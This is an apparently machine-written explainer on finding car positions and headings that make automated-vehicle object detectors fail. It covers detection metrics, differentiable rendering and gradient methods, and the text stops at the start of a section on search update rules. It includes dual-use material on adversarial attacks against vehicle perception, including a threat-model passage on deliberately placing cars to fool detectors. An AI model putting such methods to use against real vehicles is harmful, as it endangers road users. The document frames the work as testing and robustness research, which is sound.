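# Static adversarial driving scenes: searching for vehicle poses that make object detectors fail

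## What is a static adversarial driving scene?

A static adversarial driving scene is a computer-generated image of traffic, seen from the driver's position, in which a search program has placed or turned one or more cars so that an object detector makes a mistake. An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the things in an image and gives each box a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Automated vehicles use detectors to find other road users in camera images. "Static" means that the scene is a single image of one moment.

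Take a street with a car parked at the kerb a few metres ahead. A program slides the car slightly towards the middle of the road, turns it by a few degrees and draws the image again. A person who compares the two images sees the same parked car in both. The detector put a tight box around the car in the first image. In the second it outputs no box for the car, or a box around half of it, or a correct box plus a pedestrian where there is only pavement. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, print pairs of images of roughly this kind, in which a detector misses a grey car right in front of the camera or reports pedestrians who do not exist. (Only roughly, because their program changed the colour of the cars as well, so the pictures do not isolate the effect of moving and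 turning them.)

An object's *pose* is its position and orientation. For a car on a flat road, the pose consists of two ground coordinates and a heading angle. The *ego vehicle* is the automated vehicle whose camera captures the scene.

### How a detector is scored

A detector almost never draws exactly the same box as a human annotator, so evaluation needs a rule for which boxes count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box around a car is 90 pixels wide, and the detector's box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 60 pixels of width and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.5. This is the most common threshold for a correct detection, and if the box were any further to the right, it would count as an error.

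*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives the standard bookkeeping. A box above the threshold is a true positive (TP), a box below it is a false positive (FP), and a real object that the detector fails to find is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Both depend on how confident a box must be before it counts at all. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe how evaluators deal with this: they vary the confidence threshold, compute precision and recall at each setting, and plot the one against the other. The area under the resulting curve is the average precision (AP) for one class of object, and the mean over all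 classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. In the notation of *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023), with $\tilde p(\tilde r)$ for the precision at recall $\tilde r$ and $n$ for the number of classes,

$$p_{interp}(r) = \max_{\tilde r \ge r} \tilde p(\tilde r), \qquad AP = \int_0^1 p_{interp}(r)\,dr, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} AP_i.$$

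The maximum in the first formula smooths the curve by replacing the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or any higher one.

An example shows why mAP needs careful reading. An image contains one real car, and the detector outputs two boxes: a false alarm with confidence 0.9 and a correct box around the car with confidence 0.8.

| Boxes that count | TP | FP | Precision | Recall |
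|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 and above | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence 0.8 and above | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The best precision at any level of recall is 0.5, so the area under the curve, the average precision (AP), is 0.5 even though the detector has found every car. Swapping the two confidences ranks the correct box first, so precision is 1 at a recall of 1 and AP rises to 1, although the false alarm is still there and neither box has moved. With $k$ false alarms ranked above the one true box, AP is $1/(k+1)$.

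mAP can fall even when a detector misses no cars. Jain and colleagues report that mAP fell from 99.4 to 82 on scenes with moved and turned cars, while recall stayed at 100.

The false alarm in the example could also be a second box around a real car. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) explain in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors, that each real object can match at most one box. If two boxes qualify, the one with the larger overlap becomes the true positive and the other counts as a false positive. So a detector also gets an AP of 0.5 if it draws two boxes around the same car and gives the looser one higher confidence. Evaluators pool the boxes from every image in the test set before ranking them, so a confident false alarm in one image lowers the precision credited to correct boxes in another.

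A detector can also find the car and still lose half the score, because many evaluations average mAP over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If a scene has one car and the detector predicts a single box with an IoU of 0.72, the box passes at five thresholds and fails at the other five, which gives an average of 0.5.

Bolya and colleagues sort errors into six types. They count a box as a good fit if its IoU is at least 0.5 and as background if its IoU is below 0.1. The street examples in the table are illustrative.

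| Error | Condition | In a street scene |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A well-placed box labels a car as a bus |
| Localization | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | The box covers only the rear of the car |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A box around the rear says "cyclist" |
| Duplicate | Right class, good fit, but a higher-scoring box already has the match | Two boxes on one car |
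| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | A pedestrian on an empty pavement |
| Missed object | No box finds the object, and no error above accounts for it | No box on the car ahead |

A missed car and a duplicate box may lower mAP by the same amount, even though they have very different consequences for a vehicle that has to decide whether to brake. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a set of template safety arguments, similarly notes that average precision and average recall are meant for comparing algorithms and give fairly limited information about how well a particular configuration performs in absolute terms.

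A recall of 100% can also mislead if the reader doesn't know the confidence threshold used to calculate it. If the evaluation counts boxes with a confidence as low as 0.05, recall does not change when the detector's confidence in a car drops from 0.95 to 0.05. A vehicle whose software discards boxes with a confidence under 0.5 would then miss that car.

### From pixels to scene parameters

Research on adversarial examples began with pixels. An adversarial example, in the original sense, is an image that someone has altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Write $x$ for the image, $F$ for the model and $\delta$ for the change to the pixel values. The task is to find the smallest change that alters the output:

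$$\min_{\delta}\ \mu(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x),$$

where $\mu$ measures the size of the change. The resulting noise is often too faint for a person to notice. It is also, as Jain and colleagues point out, usually impossible to produce in the real world, because the pattern has to arrive at the model pixel by pixel and no street looks like that.

Their alternative is to leave the pixels alone and change the thing that the image depicts. A vector $\theta$ describes the scene: where each car stands and which way it faces, its colour and texture, the position of the camera, the light, the weather. A renderer $R$, which is a program that turns such a description into an image, produces $R(\theta)$. The detector takes that image as its input, so the whole chain from scene to boxes is $F(R(\theta))$. The search now looks for a small change $\pi$ to the description:

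$$\min_{\pi}\ \nu(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad F(R(\theta+\pi)) \neq F(R(\theta)).$$

Jain and colleagues call the altered scene $\theta+\pi$ a *semantic counterexample*. It is a counterexample to semantic robustness, their term for the requirement that a small change in the scene cause only a small change in the output.

This definition has two problems when $F$ is a detector and $\pi$ moves a car. The first is the inequality. If a car moves half a metre to the left, a good detector moves its box to the left too, so the output should change. The test must therefore compare the new output with the correct answer for the new scene. The correct answer for the old scene works only if the movement is too small to matter. The second problem is the measure $\nu$. A shift in metres, a turn in degrees and a change of weather have no common unit, and the paper notes in a footnote that it is unclear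 whether any single function captures distance in such a mixed space.

Searching over vehicle poses instead of pixels makes the search much smaller and more meaningful. An image of 1,000 by 400 pixels in three colours contains 1.2 million numbers, and a pixel attack may alter all of them, whereas three numbers describe the pose of a car on a flat road. Moving the car half a metre still changes thousands of pixels from car to road or from road to car, which is far outside the limits of an ordinary pixel attack. But the change to the scene is small, and every image in the search shows an ordinary car, within the limits of the renderer.

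Pose is also only one part of $\theta$, and other researchers have mostly changed other parts, such as the paint or the shape. Some cover the vehicle with a camouflage pattern computed to make detectors fail. Others move the corner points of its 3D model until the detector errs. Both methods produce an unusual object, whereas changing the pose leaves the car itself unaltered.

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that use differentiable renderers, which can also compute how each pixel changes with each scene parameter. It covers 28 works, 24 of which present attacks. Texture, meaning colour and surface pattern, is the target in 15 of the surveyed works, geometry in 7, pose in 5, illumination in 2 and the sensor in 1. These figures add up to more than 24 because some works alter several things. According to the survey, texture is the most common target because the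 first adversarial work dealt with flat images, and texture is the nearest 3D equivalent.

Only a minority of the papers study pose, and only a small part of those search over car poses for driving. The pose examples in the survey by Hull and colleagues mostly concern models that classify a single object or answer questions about a picture. Hull and colleagues cite *Strike (With) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019), which found that Inception-v3, an image classifier, got 97% of the pose space wrong for objects that it recognised in their usual poses. That figure should not be applied to traffic, because the study is about strange poses, and a car on its wheels can take very few of those. The counts come from a sample and may well understate the interest in pose, since the paper by Jain and colleagues is not among the 28.

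### Static and dynamic scenarios

In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) distinguish between static and dynamic scenarios based on which part of the driving system is being tested. A model that takes one frame as input, such as an object detector, needs only static scenarios. Planning and control, the parts of the system that choose a path and carry it out, need dynamic scenarios, which include the motion of everything on the road. The survey lists the work of Jain and colleagues under static scenarios.

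Formally, a driving scenario has three parts: the fixed environment, such as the shape of the road and the traffic signs; the initial conditions and properties of the objects that can move; and the behaviour of those objects over time. A static scene has only the first two. A car in it has a position and a heading but no trajectory, so the image is the same whether the car is parked or driving at 60 km/h.

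The survey also states a general objective for anyone who generates dangerous scenarios. In words: choose the distribution of scenarios so that the driving system, when it faces scenarios from that distribution, runs the highest risk on average. The survey uses $\theta$ for the parameters of that distribution and $F$ for the complete driving system. Since both letters already have a meaning above, write $\phi$ and $D$ instead, with $s$ for a scenario and $g$ for the measure of risk:

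$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_\phi(s)}\big[\,g(D(s))\,\big].$$

The measure $g$ might be the collision rate, the distance driven off the road, or a quantity based on time to collision (the time left before two vehicles collide if neither changes speed).

The search for a static adversarial scene simplifies this formula in three ways. It replaces the distribution with a single scene, replaces the driving system with its detector, and makes $g$ a measure of detection error. The last change matters most, because $g$ in the full formula measures what happens to the vehicle, and a wrong box is at most an early cause of that.

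Ding and colleagues add that a search should not target risk alone. The scenarios must also be plausible, and testers want many different failures, but a search tends to return the same one repeatedly. Adversarial methods are prone to unrealistic and repetitive results because they concentrate on a small set of scenarios and, unless constrained, readily produce ones that break basic traffic rules.

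### Who would use such scenes

Testers are the obvious users of these scenes. Ding and colleagues give the rarity of crashes in recorded traffic as the main reason to generate scenarios, since a fleet can drive a great distance without meeting the situations in which it would fail. A tester who can search over poses does not have to wait for an awkwardly parked car to turn up. The search produces a list of weaknesses in one detector, but it does not show how often the detector will fail on the road, because the tester deliberately looked for poses that cause failures.

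Developers also use the same images as training data. Because the renderer places each car, it can supply the correct bounding boxes with the image. Developers can then add the failures to the training set, hoping that the next version gets them right. Ding and colleagues warn that adversarial scenarios usually represent worst cases, and that a driving system trained on them may become robust but overcautious.

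The word "adversarial" suggests a third user, someone who arranges real cars to make a passing vehicle's object detector fail. Security researchers describe this attacker with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Hull and colleagues list five goals from the literature: a wrong class, a wrong or missing detection, lowered confidence, misjudged motion and misjudged depth. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internals, including the gradients that show which way to change the scene, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs.

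Deliberately parking a car to fool a detector seems unlikely to be a serious threat. The attacker would need the detector or a good copy of it, a faithful 3D model of the street, and the ability to park as precisely as the computed pose requires. The attack also depends on the parked car's pose relative to the ego vehicle's camera, which changes constantly as the ego vehicle moves. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 1.4 metres between frames if its camera takes ten a second. Camouflage paint is better suited to these changes because it travels with the car and its designer can optimise it for many viewing angles. An attacker who can leave a car anywhere on a public road also has simpler ways to cause an accident.

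The better reason to care about pose is that a car can end up by accident in one that makes a detector fail. People park crookedly at the kerb every day without knowing anything about the detector, whereas a computed pattern would not appear on a car's doors by chance.

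## How can a detector's error be traced back to the position of a car?

The simplest way to find a bad pose is to repeatedly move the car, render the image and run the detector, keeping each pose that gives a worse result. A differentiable renderer offers a more direct way. If every step from the car's pose to the detector's error has a derivative, a program can calculate from one image which small movement of the car would raise the error fastest. However, ordinary rendering has no usable derivative at the outline of an object, and moving the car moves its outline.

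### From pose to loss

Graphics programs store a car as a mesh, a surface of many small triangles that meet at corner points, the vertices. Write $m_i$ for the position of vertex $i$ relative to the centre of the car, and $q = (X_c, Z_c, \psi)$ for the pose: metres to the right of the camera, metres ahead of it, and heading. To place the car in the scene, the program rotates every vertex by the heading and then shifts it:

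$$V_i = Q_\psi\, m_i + (X_c, Y_c, Z_c)^\top .$$

Here $Q_\psi$ is a rotation about the vertical axis, and the road fixes the height $Y_c$.

The camera then projects each vertex onto the image. In the pinhole model, the simplest description of a camera, a vertex at $V_i = (X_i, Y_i, Z_i)$ appears at

$$u_i = f\,\frac{X_i}{Z_i}, \qquad v_i = f\,\frac{Y_i}{Z_i},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, and $u$ and $v$ count pixels to the right of the image centre and below it.

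The renderer then converts the triangles into pixels, a step called rasterisation. For each pixel, it finds the triangles that cover the pixel, picks the nearest one, and computes a colour from the triangle's paint and the light falling on it. Finally, the detector processes the pixel values $I_1, \dots, I_K$, and a loss function reduces its output to a single number $L$, which rises as the detector does worse.

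The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of these steps:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_k} \sum_{i} \frac{\partial I_k}{\partial (u_i, v_i)}\; \frac{\partial (u_i, v_i)}{\partial V_i}\; \frac{\partial V_i}{\partial q} .$$

| Factor | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $\partial L / \partial I_k$ | How the loss changes when pixel $k$ gets brighter | Backpropagation through the detector, as in training |
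| $\partial I_k / \partial (u_i, v_i)$ | How pixel $k$ changes when vertex $i$ moves across the image | The rasteriser, and the source of the trouble |
| $\partial (u_i, v_i) / \partial V_i$ | How the vertex moves across the image when it moves in space | The projection formula |
| $\partial V_i / \partial q$ | How the vertex moves in space when the car moves or turns | The placement formula |

The formula accounts only for how the triangles move across the image. A full renderer adds more terms, because turning the car also changes how its doors reflect light and where its shadow falls.

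Jain and colleagues write the same rule more compactly, with one matrix (the Jacobian) for the whole renderer. They multiply its transpose by the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. In practice a program works backwards from the loss, one step at a time, and obtains the gradients for all scene parameters in a single pass without ever building the matrix.

Recall and mAP cannot serve as $L$ because they stay constant until a box crosses a threshold or the order of two confidences changes, so their gradient is almost always zero. Jain and colleagues instead use the confidence term of their detector's training loss. The detector, SqueezeDet, also has loss terms for the box coordinates and the class. For image classifiers, they use the raw score of the correct class instead of its probability. This probably helps when the classifier is nearly certain, because the derivative of a class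 probability $p$ with respect to its raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

Each pixel contributes its own term to $\partial L / \partial q$. Before summing these terms, a tester can also view them as an image to check whether the effect comes from the car's outline, its shadow or a reflection in a window.

### What one metre does to the image

If a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and the rear of a car is 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right, the middle of the rear appears $700 \times 2/20 = 70$ pixels to the right of the image centre. Moving the car one metre further to the right shifts this point by 35 pixels, to 105. Moving the car one metre further away instead shifts the point by only 3.3 pixels and shrinks the rear, which is 1.8 metres wide, from 63 pixels to 60 in the image. The rate of shift is 3.5 pixels per metre at 20 metres and falls as the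 car recedes.

The derivatives of the projection formula give the general rule:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial X} = \frac{f}{Z} = 35 \text{ pixels per metre}, \qquad \frac{\partial u}{\partial Z} = -\frac{fX}{Z^2} = -3.5 \text{ pixels per metre}.$$

Their ratio is $Z/X$, here 10. All else being equal, the gradient for sideways movement will be about ten times as large as the gradient for distance. A search that moves the car in proportion to the gradient will push it sideways and hardly change its distance, unless the program scales the two directions separately. The imbalance grows as the car gets further away. At 40 metres, with the same sideways offset, the rates are 17.5 and 0.9 pixels per metre. If the car is straight ahead, the middle of its rear stays in the same place in the image as it drives away, and only its outline shrinks.

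Heading is an angle, so its unit differs from that of position. If the car is 4.5 metres long and turns about its centre, the rear is 2.25 metres from the axis, and a turn of one degree moves it sideways by about 4 centimetres, or 1.4 pixels. Most programs use radians, which makes the same rate 79 pixels per radian. The choice of unit therefore partly determines whether heading seems to matter more or less than position.

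These rates describe movement in the image, and a larger movement does not necessarily change the loss more. Many detectors apply the same filters everywhere in the image, so a car that slides sideways in front of a plain background may produce much the same output at its new position. A small change in the car's size might change the output strongly.

### Why the outline has no ordinary derivative

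Suppose the car has a brightness of 0.2 and the road 0.6, and a pixel just to the right of the car shows road. A rasteriser usually decides what a pixel shows by testing the pixel's centre. As the car slides to the right, the pixel stays at 0.6 until the car's edge passes its centre, then jumps to 0.2. The derivative of the pixel's brightness with respect to the car's position is zero before and after the jump and undefined at the jump. At 35 pixels per metre, moving the car 3 centimetres is enough to turn one column of pixels from road into car, yet a program that differentiates the rendering code gets a derivative of zero for every pixel.

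The survey *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to a single operation, the choice of the nearest triangle. Projection, shading and the blending of colours within a triangle are all differentiable. The choice of triangle is not, because its result is an identification number, and there are no values between triangle 17 and triangle 18. In the survey's example, a white triangle sits next to two black ones. A pixel in the white triangle gets a weighted average of the colours at the three corners. All three are white and the weights add up to one, so the pixel stays white as long as the triangle covers it, and the derivative of its colour with respect to the corners' positions is exactly zero. But if one corner moves far enough, the pixel turns black.

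If the car's texture includes a number plate or a dark window, the pattern moves across the pixels as the car moves. Ordinary differentiation captures this movement but still misses the movement of the car's outline.

The way out is to treat a pixel as the average colour over a small area instead of the colour at one point. A pixel that the car covers halfway then has a brightness of 0.4, and it darkens by 0.4 for every pixel-width that the edge advances. The jump has become a slope. Write $f$ for the colour at each point of the pixel, with any weighting that the pixel's filter applies. The derivative of the average has two parts:

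$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q} \iint f \,dx\,dy \;=\; \underbrace{\iint \frac{\partial f}{\partial q}\,dx\,dy}_{\text{interior}} \;+\; \underbrace{\int_{\text{edges}} s\,(f_a - f_b)\,dt}_{\text{boundary}} .$$

The interior term covers gradual changes such as shading and sliding textures. In the boundary term, $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the colours on the two sides of an edge, and $s$ is the rate at which side $a$ advances over side $b$ as the pose changes. Li, Aittala and colleagues derive this split in full in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*. They also explain why a ray tracer does not find the boundary term by itself. It estimates the average colour from random points in the pixel, and the chance that a random point lands exactly on an edge is zero. The program therefore returns only the interior term, which looks like a normal gradient.

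Repainting a car largely avoids this problem, because every pixel still shows the same triangle and its colour changes smoothly with the paint. Moving the car, by contrast, shifts its outline and every edge where it hides something or something hides it. *RenderBender* reproduces an attack formula from an early paper on adversarial shapes. The formula passes the gradient from the image to the directions the triangles face, and from there to the vertices. This can work for dents and bumps, which alter the shading. But when a car moves without turning, its triangles all keep facing the same way, so the formula would give a gradient of zero for any change of position.

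An object's outline can carry enough information to estimate its pose. Wu and Jiang (2019), in *Analytical Derivatives for Differentiable Renderer*, estimated 3D poses from silhouettes alone, seen from several viewpoints, and reported competitive results. Pidhorskyi, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Rasterized Edge Gradients*, tested the effect of omitting the boundary term by fitting the shape and texture of coarse meshes to images of eight objects. With interior gradients only, the final images averaged 20.1 decibels on a standard measure of image similarity (higher is better), against 28.8 with the paper's own edge gradients, so the squared pixel error was roughly seven times as large. A chair and a hot dog came out tolerably even without edge gradients, but a ship and a drum kit did not. Every vertex moved on its own in this experiment, so the figures do not carry over directly to a rigid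 car with three pose parameters, though the gradient for the car's pose depends on the same boundary term.

### Reading the edge from the finished image

The simplest remedy is to keep the renderer unchanged and approximate a gradient afterwards. OpenDR (2014) draws a sharp image, then compares each pixel with its neighbours. If the pixel to the right is darker, OpenDR's gradient is based on the assumption that moving the surface left would bring the darker colour here. Next to an outline, it changes the comparison to avoid mixing the two sides. The Neural 3D Mesh Renderer (2018) revisits the edges of the triangles, measures the colour difference across each one, and spreads the effect over nearby pixels, weakening it with distance. It also takes the loss into account. For example, if a white pixel should be darker, a nearby corner receives a gradient because moving it could expose the black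 background, but the corner receives none if the pixel should be brighter, since no movement would help.

Both methods assume that brightness moves with the surface. In a counterexample constructed by Li and colleagues, a flat plane under a nearby lamp moves to the right while the lamp stays still. The bright spot stays under the lamp, so the image should change only at the plane's edges, but OpenDR and the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer both compute changes around the bright spot. A car moving under a street lamp would cause the same error.

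Another weakness, noted in *Soft Rasterizer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), is that neither renderer can pass a gradient to triangles hidden in the image or adjust a triangle's depth. A visible car's distance still has a gradient, since the projection formula links distance to the size of the car's outline. But if a van completely hides a car, the car has no visible edge, so the gradient for its pose is zero.

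Later rasterisers handle the edges more carefully. Nvdiffrast, from 2020, estimates how much of each edge pixel the triangle covers and blends the two colours accordingly, which turns the jump into a slope at the price of a slightly altered image. Pidhorskyi and colleagues leave the image unaltered. They treat every outline as a staircase of short vertical and horizontal edges that lie exactly between pixels. Let $A$ be the pixel to the left of such an edge and $B$ the pixel to the right, and write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the rate at which the loss changes as each of them gets brighter. The effect of the edge's position $p$ on the loss is then the average of the two rates times the difference in brightness,

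$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{g_A + g_B}{2}\,(I_A - I_B),$$

plus the interior term. The renderer passes this gradient to the triangle in front, because the surface behind has no influence on where the edge lies.

With this formula, we can trace the example of the car 20 metres ahead from loss to pose. Suppose that, in one row of pixels, the loss rises by 0.4 for each unit of brightness at both edges of the car. At the right edge, $A$ is the car (brightness 0.2) and $B$ is the road (0.6), so $\partial L/\partial p = 0.4 \times (-0.4) = -0.16$. At the left edge, $A$ is the road and $B$ is the car, so the result is $+0.16$. The left edge is 1.1 metres to the right of the camera and the right edge is 2.9 metres to the right, so as the car drives away, the left edge moves towards the image centre at 1.9 pixels per metre and the right edge at 5.1.

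| Edge | $\partial L/\partial p$ | Contribution per metre to the right | Contribution per metre further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +0.16 | +5.6 | −0.3 |
| Right | −0.16 | −5.6 | +0.8 |
| Sum | | 0 | +0.5 |

The sideways gradient cancels out but the distance gradient does not, even though the image moves ten times as fast when the car moves sideways. The loss values are invented, and a real detector will rarely respond so evenly on both sides of a car. The camera's geometry sets the scale of each contribution to the gradient, and the detector's response determines how much remains when the contributions are added together.

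### Blurring the edge

Liu and colleagues change the rendering itself. In their Soft Rasterizer, a triangle has no sharp border. Each triangle $j$ covers each pixel $i$ to a degree between 0 and 1,

$$D_j^i = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\pm\frac{d^2(i,j)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the nearest edge of the triangle, and the sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside it. On the edge, the coverage is 0.5. At a distance of $\sqrt{\sigma}$ it is 0.73 inside and 0.27 outside, and at twice that distance 0.98 and 0.02. So $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur. The colour of the pixel is a weighted average over all the triangles and the background, with more weight for triangles that cover the pixel well and triangles that are close to the camera. A further parameter, $\gamma$, controls how strongly the nearest triangle dominates.

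Every operation is now smooth, and the gradient is that of the image the program rendered. Hidden triangles also contribute slightly to the image, so a car behind a van receives a gradient. Liu and colleagues also report that the blur helps the search avoid getting stuck, because a pixel's gradient can reach an edge some distance away. These benefits depend on how much blur there is. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ approach zero, the image approaches an ordinary sharp one, and the gradient away from the edge disappears again.

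A detector trained on sharp photographs may fail on a rendered car mainly because the blur makes the car's edges soft and partly transparent, rather than because of its pose. A tester who uses this kind of renderer should render the final pose again with sharp edges and count the failure only if the detector still fails.

### Ray tracing

Rasterisers of this kind usually leave out light that bounces between surfaces, and often shadows too. Ray tracers simulate the paths of light through the scene, and they have to find edges in shadows and reflections as well as in the direct view.

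Redner, the program that Li and colleagues released in 2018, computes the boundary term directly. It identifies the silhouette edges, which are a small fraction of the edges in a mesh. It then picks random points on them, traces one ray on each side, and multiplies the colour difference by the rate at which the edge moves. If another object hides the chosen point, both rays hit that object and return the same colour, so the point correctly contributes nothing. For shadows, Redner applies the same procedure as seen from the point on the road where the shadow falls. The resulting gradient is unbiased, meaning that the noisy individual estimates average to the correct value. In three test scenes it agreed with direct numerical differentiation to within 1%, and the numerical method typically needed a hundred to a thousand times as many samples for the same accuracy.

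Li and colleagues also traced a classifier's error all the way back to the scene. They took a stop sign that VGG16, an image classifier, recognised as a street sign with 53% confidence, and used the gradient to change 2,256 parameters describing the sign's position, rotation and shape, the camera and the light. After five steps, the classifier's top answer was "handrail". They caution that this is not a reliable way to attack a network, because computer-generated scenes differ statistically from photographs. Because the parameters included the sign's shape, we can also learn little from the result about the effect of moving and turning the sign alone.

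Redner's accuracy makes it slow. Computing gradients took 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone. On an ordinary processor, a 256 by 256 pixel image took seconds to minutes, even with only four samples per pixel. Finding edges also becomes harder as the scene gains detail, and a street with trees and railings has a great many edges.

Loubet, Holzschuch and Jakob, in *Reparameterizing Discontinuous Integrands for Differentiable Rendering*, avoid the search for edges altogether. Their method, part of the renderer Mitsuba 2, moves the sample points along with the edge. They explain it in one dimension. Let $k$ be a smooth function and $e$ the position of an edge, so that only points to the right of $e$ count:

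$$I = \int \mathbf{1}_{x > e}\; k(x)\,dx .$$

As $e$ changes, points drop in and out of the integral, and differentiating sample by sample gives zero. Now measure every point from the edge by setting $y = x - e$:

$$I = \int \mathbf{1}_{y > 0}\; k(y + e)\,dy .$$

The edge stays at $y = 0$ whatever $e$ is. Only the smooth function $k(y+e)$ depends on $e$, so ordinary differentiation gives the correct derivative, $-k(e)$.

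In a real scene, many edges cross the view and move differently, so the renderer has to guess a suitable shift from a few rays, which introduces some bias. Compared with a numerical reference, the average error in five test cases was 0.5% to 4.9% of the largest gradient for moving an object, and 0.7% to 3.7% for rotating it. A shadow on a flat surface gave the largest error in both. Bangaru, Li and Durand (2020), in *Unbiased Warped-Area Sampling for Differentiable Rendering*, call this treatment of the boundary a heuristic and derive an unbiased estimate that also uses samples away from the edges. Zhang, Roussel and Jakob, in *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*, return to sampling edges, but find them using light paths that the renderer has already traced for the image.

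### Radiance fields and Gaussian splatting

Two newer kinds of scene model have no triangles. Both come from photographs: a program adjusts the model until its renderings match the pictures.

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density $\rho$ and a colour $c$. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray through the scene, queries the network at points $s_1, s_2, \dots$ with spacing $\delta$, and blends the results from front to back:

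$$C = \sum_j T_j \left(1 - e^{-\rho_j \delta}\right) c_j, \qquad T_j = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{l<j} \rho_l\,\delta\Big).$$

$T_j$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point $j$. To move a car, the program needs a separate field for it. Before querying that field, the program converts each point $s_j$ on the ray into the car's coordinates, $Q_\psi^\top (s_j - t)$, where $t$ is the car's position. The pose therefore enters through the input of a neural network, which backpropagation handles as usual. At the car's outline, density rises steeply instead of jumping, so it has a derivative there.

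3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, coloured ellipsoids, each with a centre $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes its size and orientation. Moving the car means replacing $\mu$ with $Q_\psi \mu + t$ and $\Sigma$ with $Q_\psi \Sigma Q_\psi^\top$ for each of the car's ellipsoids. In the image, each ellipsoid becomes a smooth blob whose opacity fades away from its centre, and the renderer blends the blobs from front to back. A pixel near the car's outline therefore changes gradually as the car approaches it. A small discontinuity remains because the renderer sorts the ellipsoids by depth, and their order can switch when one passes another.

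Searches for adversarial poses have so far used such models mostly to move the camera. *RenderBender* describes ViewFool, which trained NeRF models on single objects and found that ViT-B/16 (an image classifier) was more robust to unusual viewpoints than the older ResNet-50. It also describes work that optimised camera rotations around a reconstructed face to deceive face recognition. Moving one car within a street raises further problems. The model has to separate the car from its surroundings, and the car's colours usually include the lighting from the original photographs. A car photographed in sunlight therefore still looks sunlit when it is moved into the shade, and its old shadow may remain on the road.

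### Cost, bias and realism

| Renderer | Error in the gradient | Cost | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDR, Neural 3D Mesh Renderer | Wrong where lighting varies across a surface | Low | Sharp, without shadows |
| Soft Rasterizer | Correct for the blurred image only | Low to moderate | Soft, partly transparent edges |
| Nvdiffrast, Pidhorskyi and colleagues | Unreliable for triangles smaller than a pixel | Low | Sharp, without indirect light |
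| Redner | Noisy but correct on average | 10 to 20 times that of the image | Realistic light and shadows |
| Mitsuba 2 | Small bias | High, but without a search for edges | Realistic light and shadows |
| NeRF, Gaussian splatting | Small errors from sampling or sorting | High for NeRF, low for splatting | Close to photographs, with fixed lighting |

Pidhorskyi and colleagues compared several of these programs. Mitsuba 3 and Redner, with 256 samples per pixel, were usually the most accurate, except where one surface cuts through another. The new rasteriser was faster than Mitsuba and nvdiffrast at every image size, and about as accurate as Mitsuba on large images. It was less accurate on small images because many triangles were smaller than a pixel.

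That last weakness matters for driving scenes even when the image is large. At 20 metres, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 63 by 53 pixels, or roughly 3,300 in total. A detailed car model can have tens of thousands of triangles, so most of them would be smaller than a pixel. Using a coarser model for distant cars should reduce the problem.

The simulators that developers use to test automated vehicles don't provide gradients. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) lists seven simulators and related tools, including the widely used CARLA and AirSim, and none is differentiable. Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba and PyTorch3D lack moving traffic and complex weather. The paper's framework, UNDREAM, connects a simulator to a differentiable renderer. Unreal Engine 5.7, a game engine,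 draws the realistic image, the detector processes it, and the program passes the gradient of the loss to a copy of the object in Mitsuba, which computes the update. So far UNDREAM updates only textures. Extending it to pose would be harder, because the boundary term depends on which pixels lie on the object's outline, and the outlines in the two renderers would have to match almost exactly.

Jain and colleagues used Redner for their classifiers, but for street scenes they used 3D-SDN, which draws the final image with a neural network. A tester today would probably do better to search with a fast rasteriser that has edge gradients, then render the resulting poses in a ray tracer or simulator to check whether the detector still fails.

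The gradient is easy to check when only one car moves. Shifting each of the three pose parameters slightly up and down takes six extra renderings, and the change in the loss per unit of shift should match the gradient. The shifts must be large enough to move the car's outline by a few pixels, which in the example means about 10 centimetres sideways but a metre in distance from the camera. If the measured change and the gradient disagree badly, a missing boundary term is the first thing to suspect.

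## How is the search over poses run, and what keeps the scene plausible?

The gradient gives a direction to move the car, but not how far to move it or when to stop. It also doesn't account for the rest of the street. If a detector's confidence falls as a parked car moves left, a search that only follows the gradient will keep moving the car left, even if it overlaps the next car.

### Three update rules

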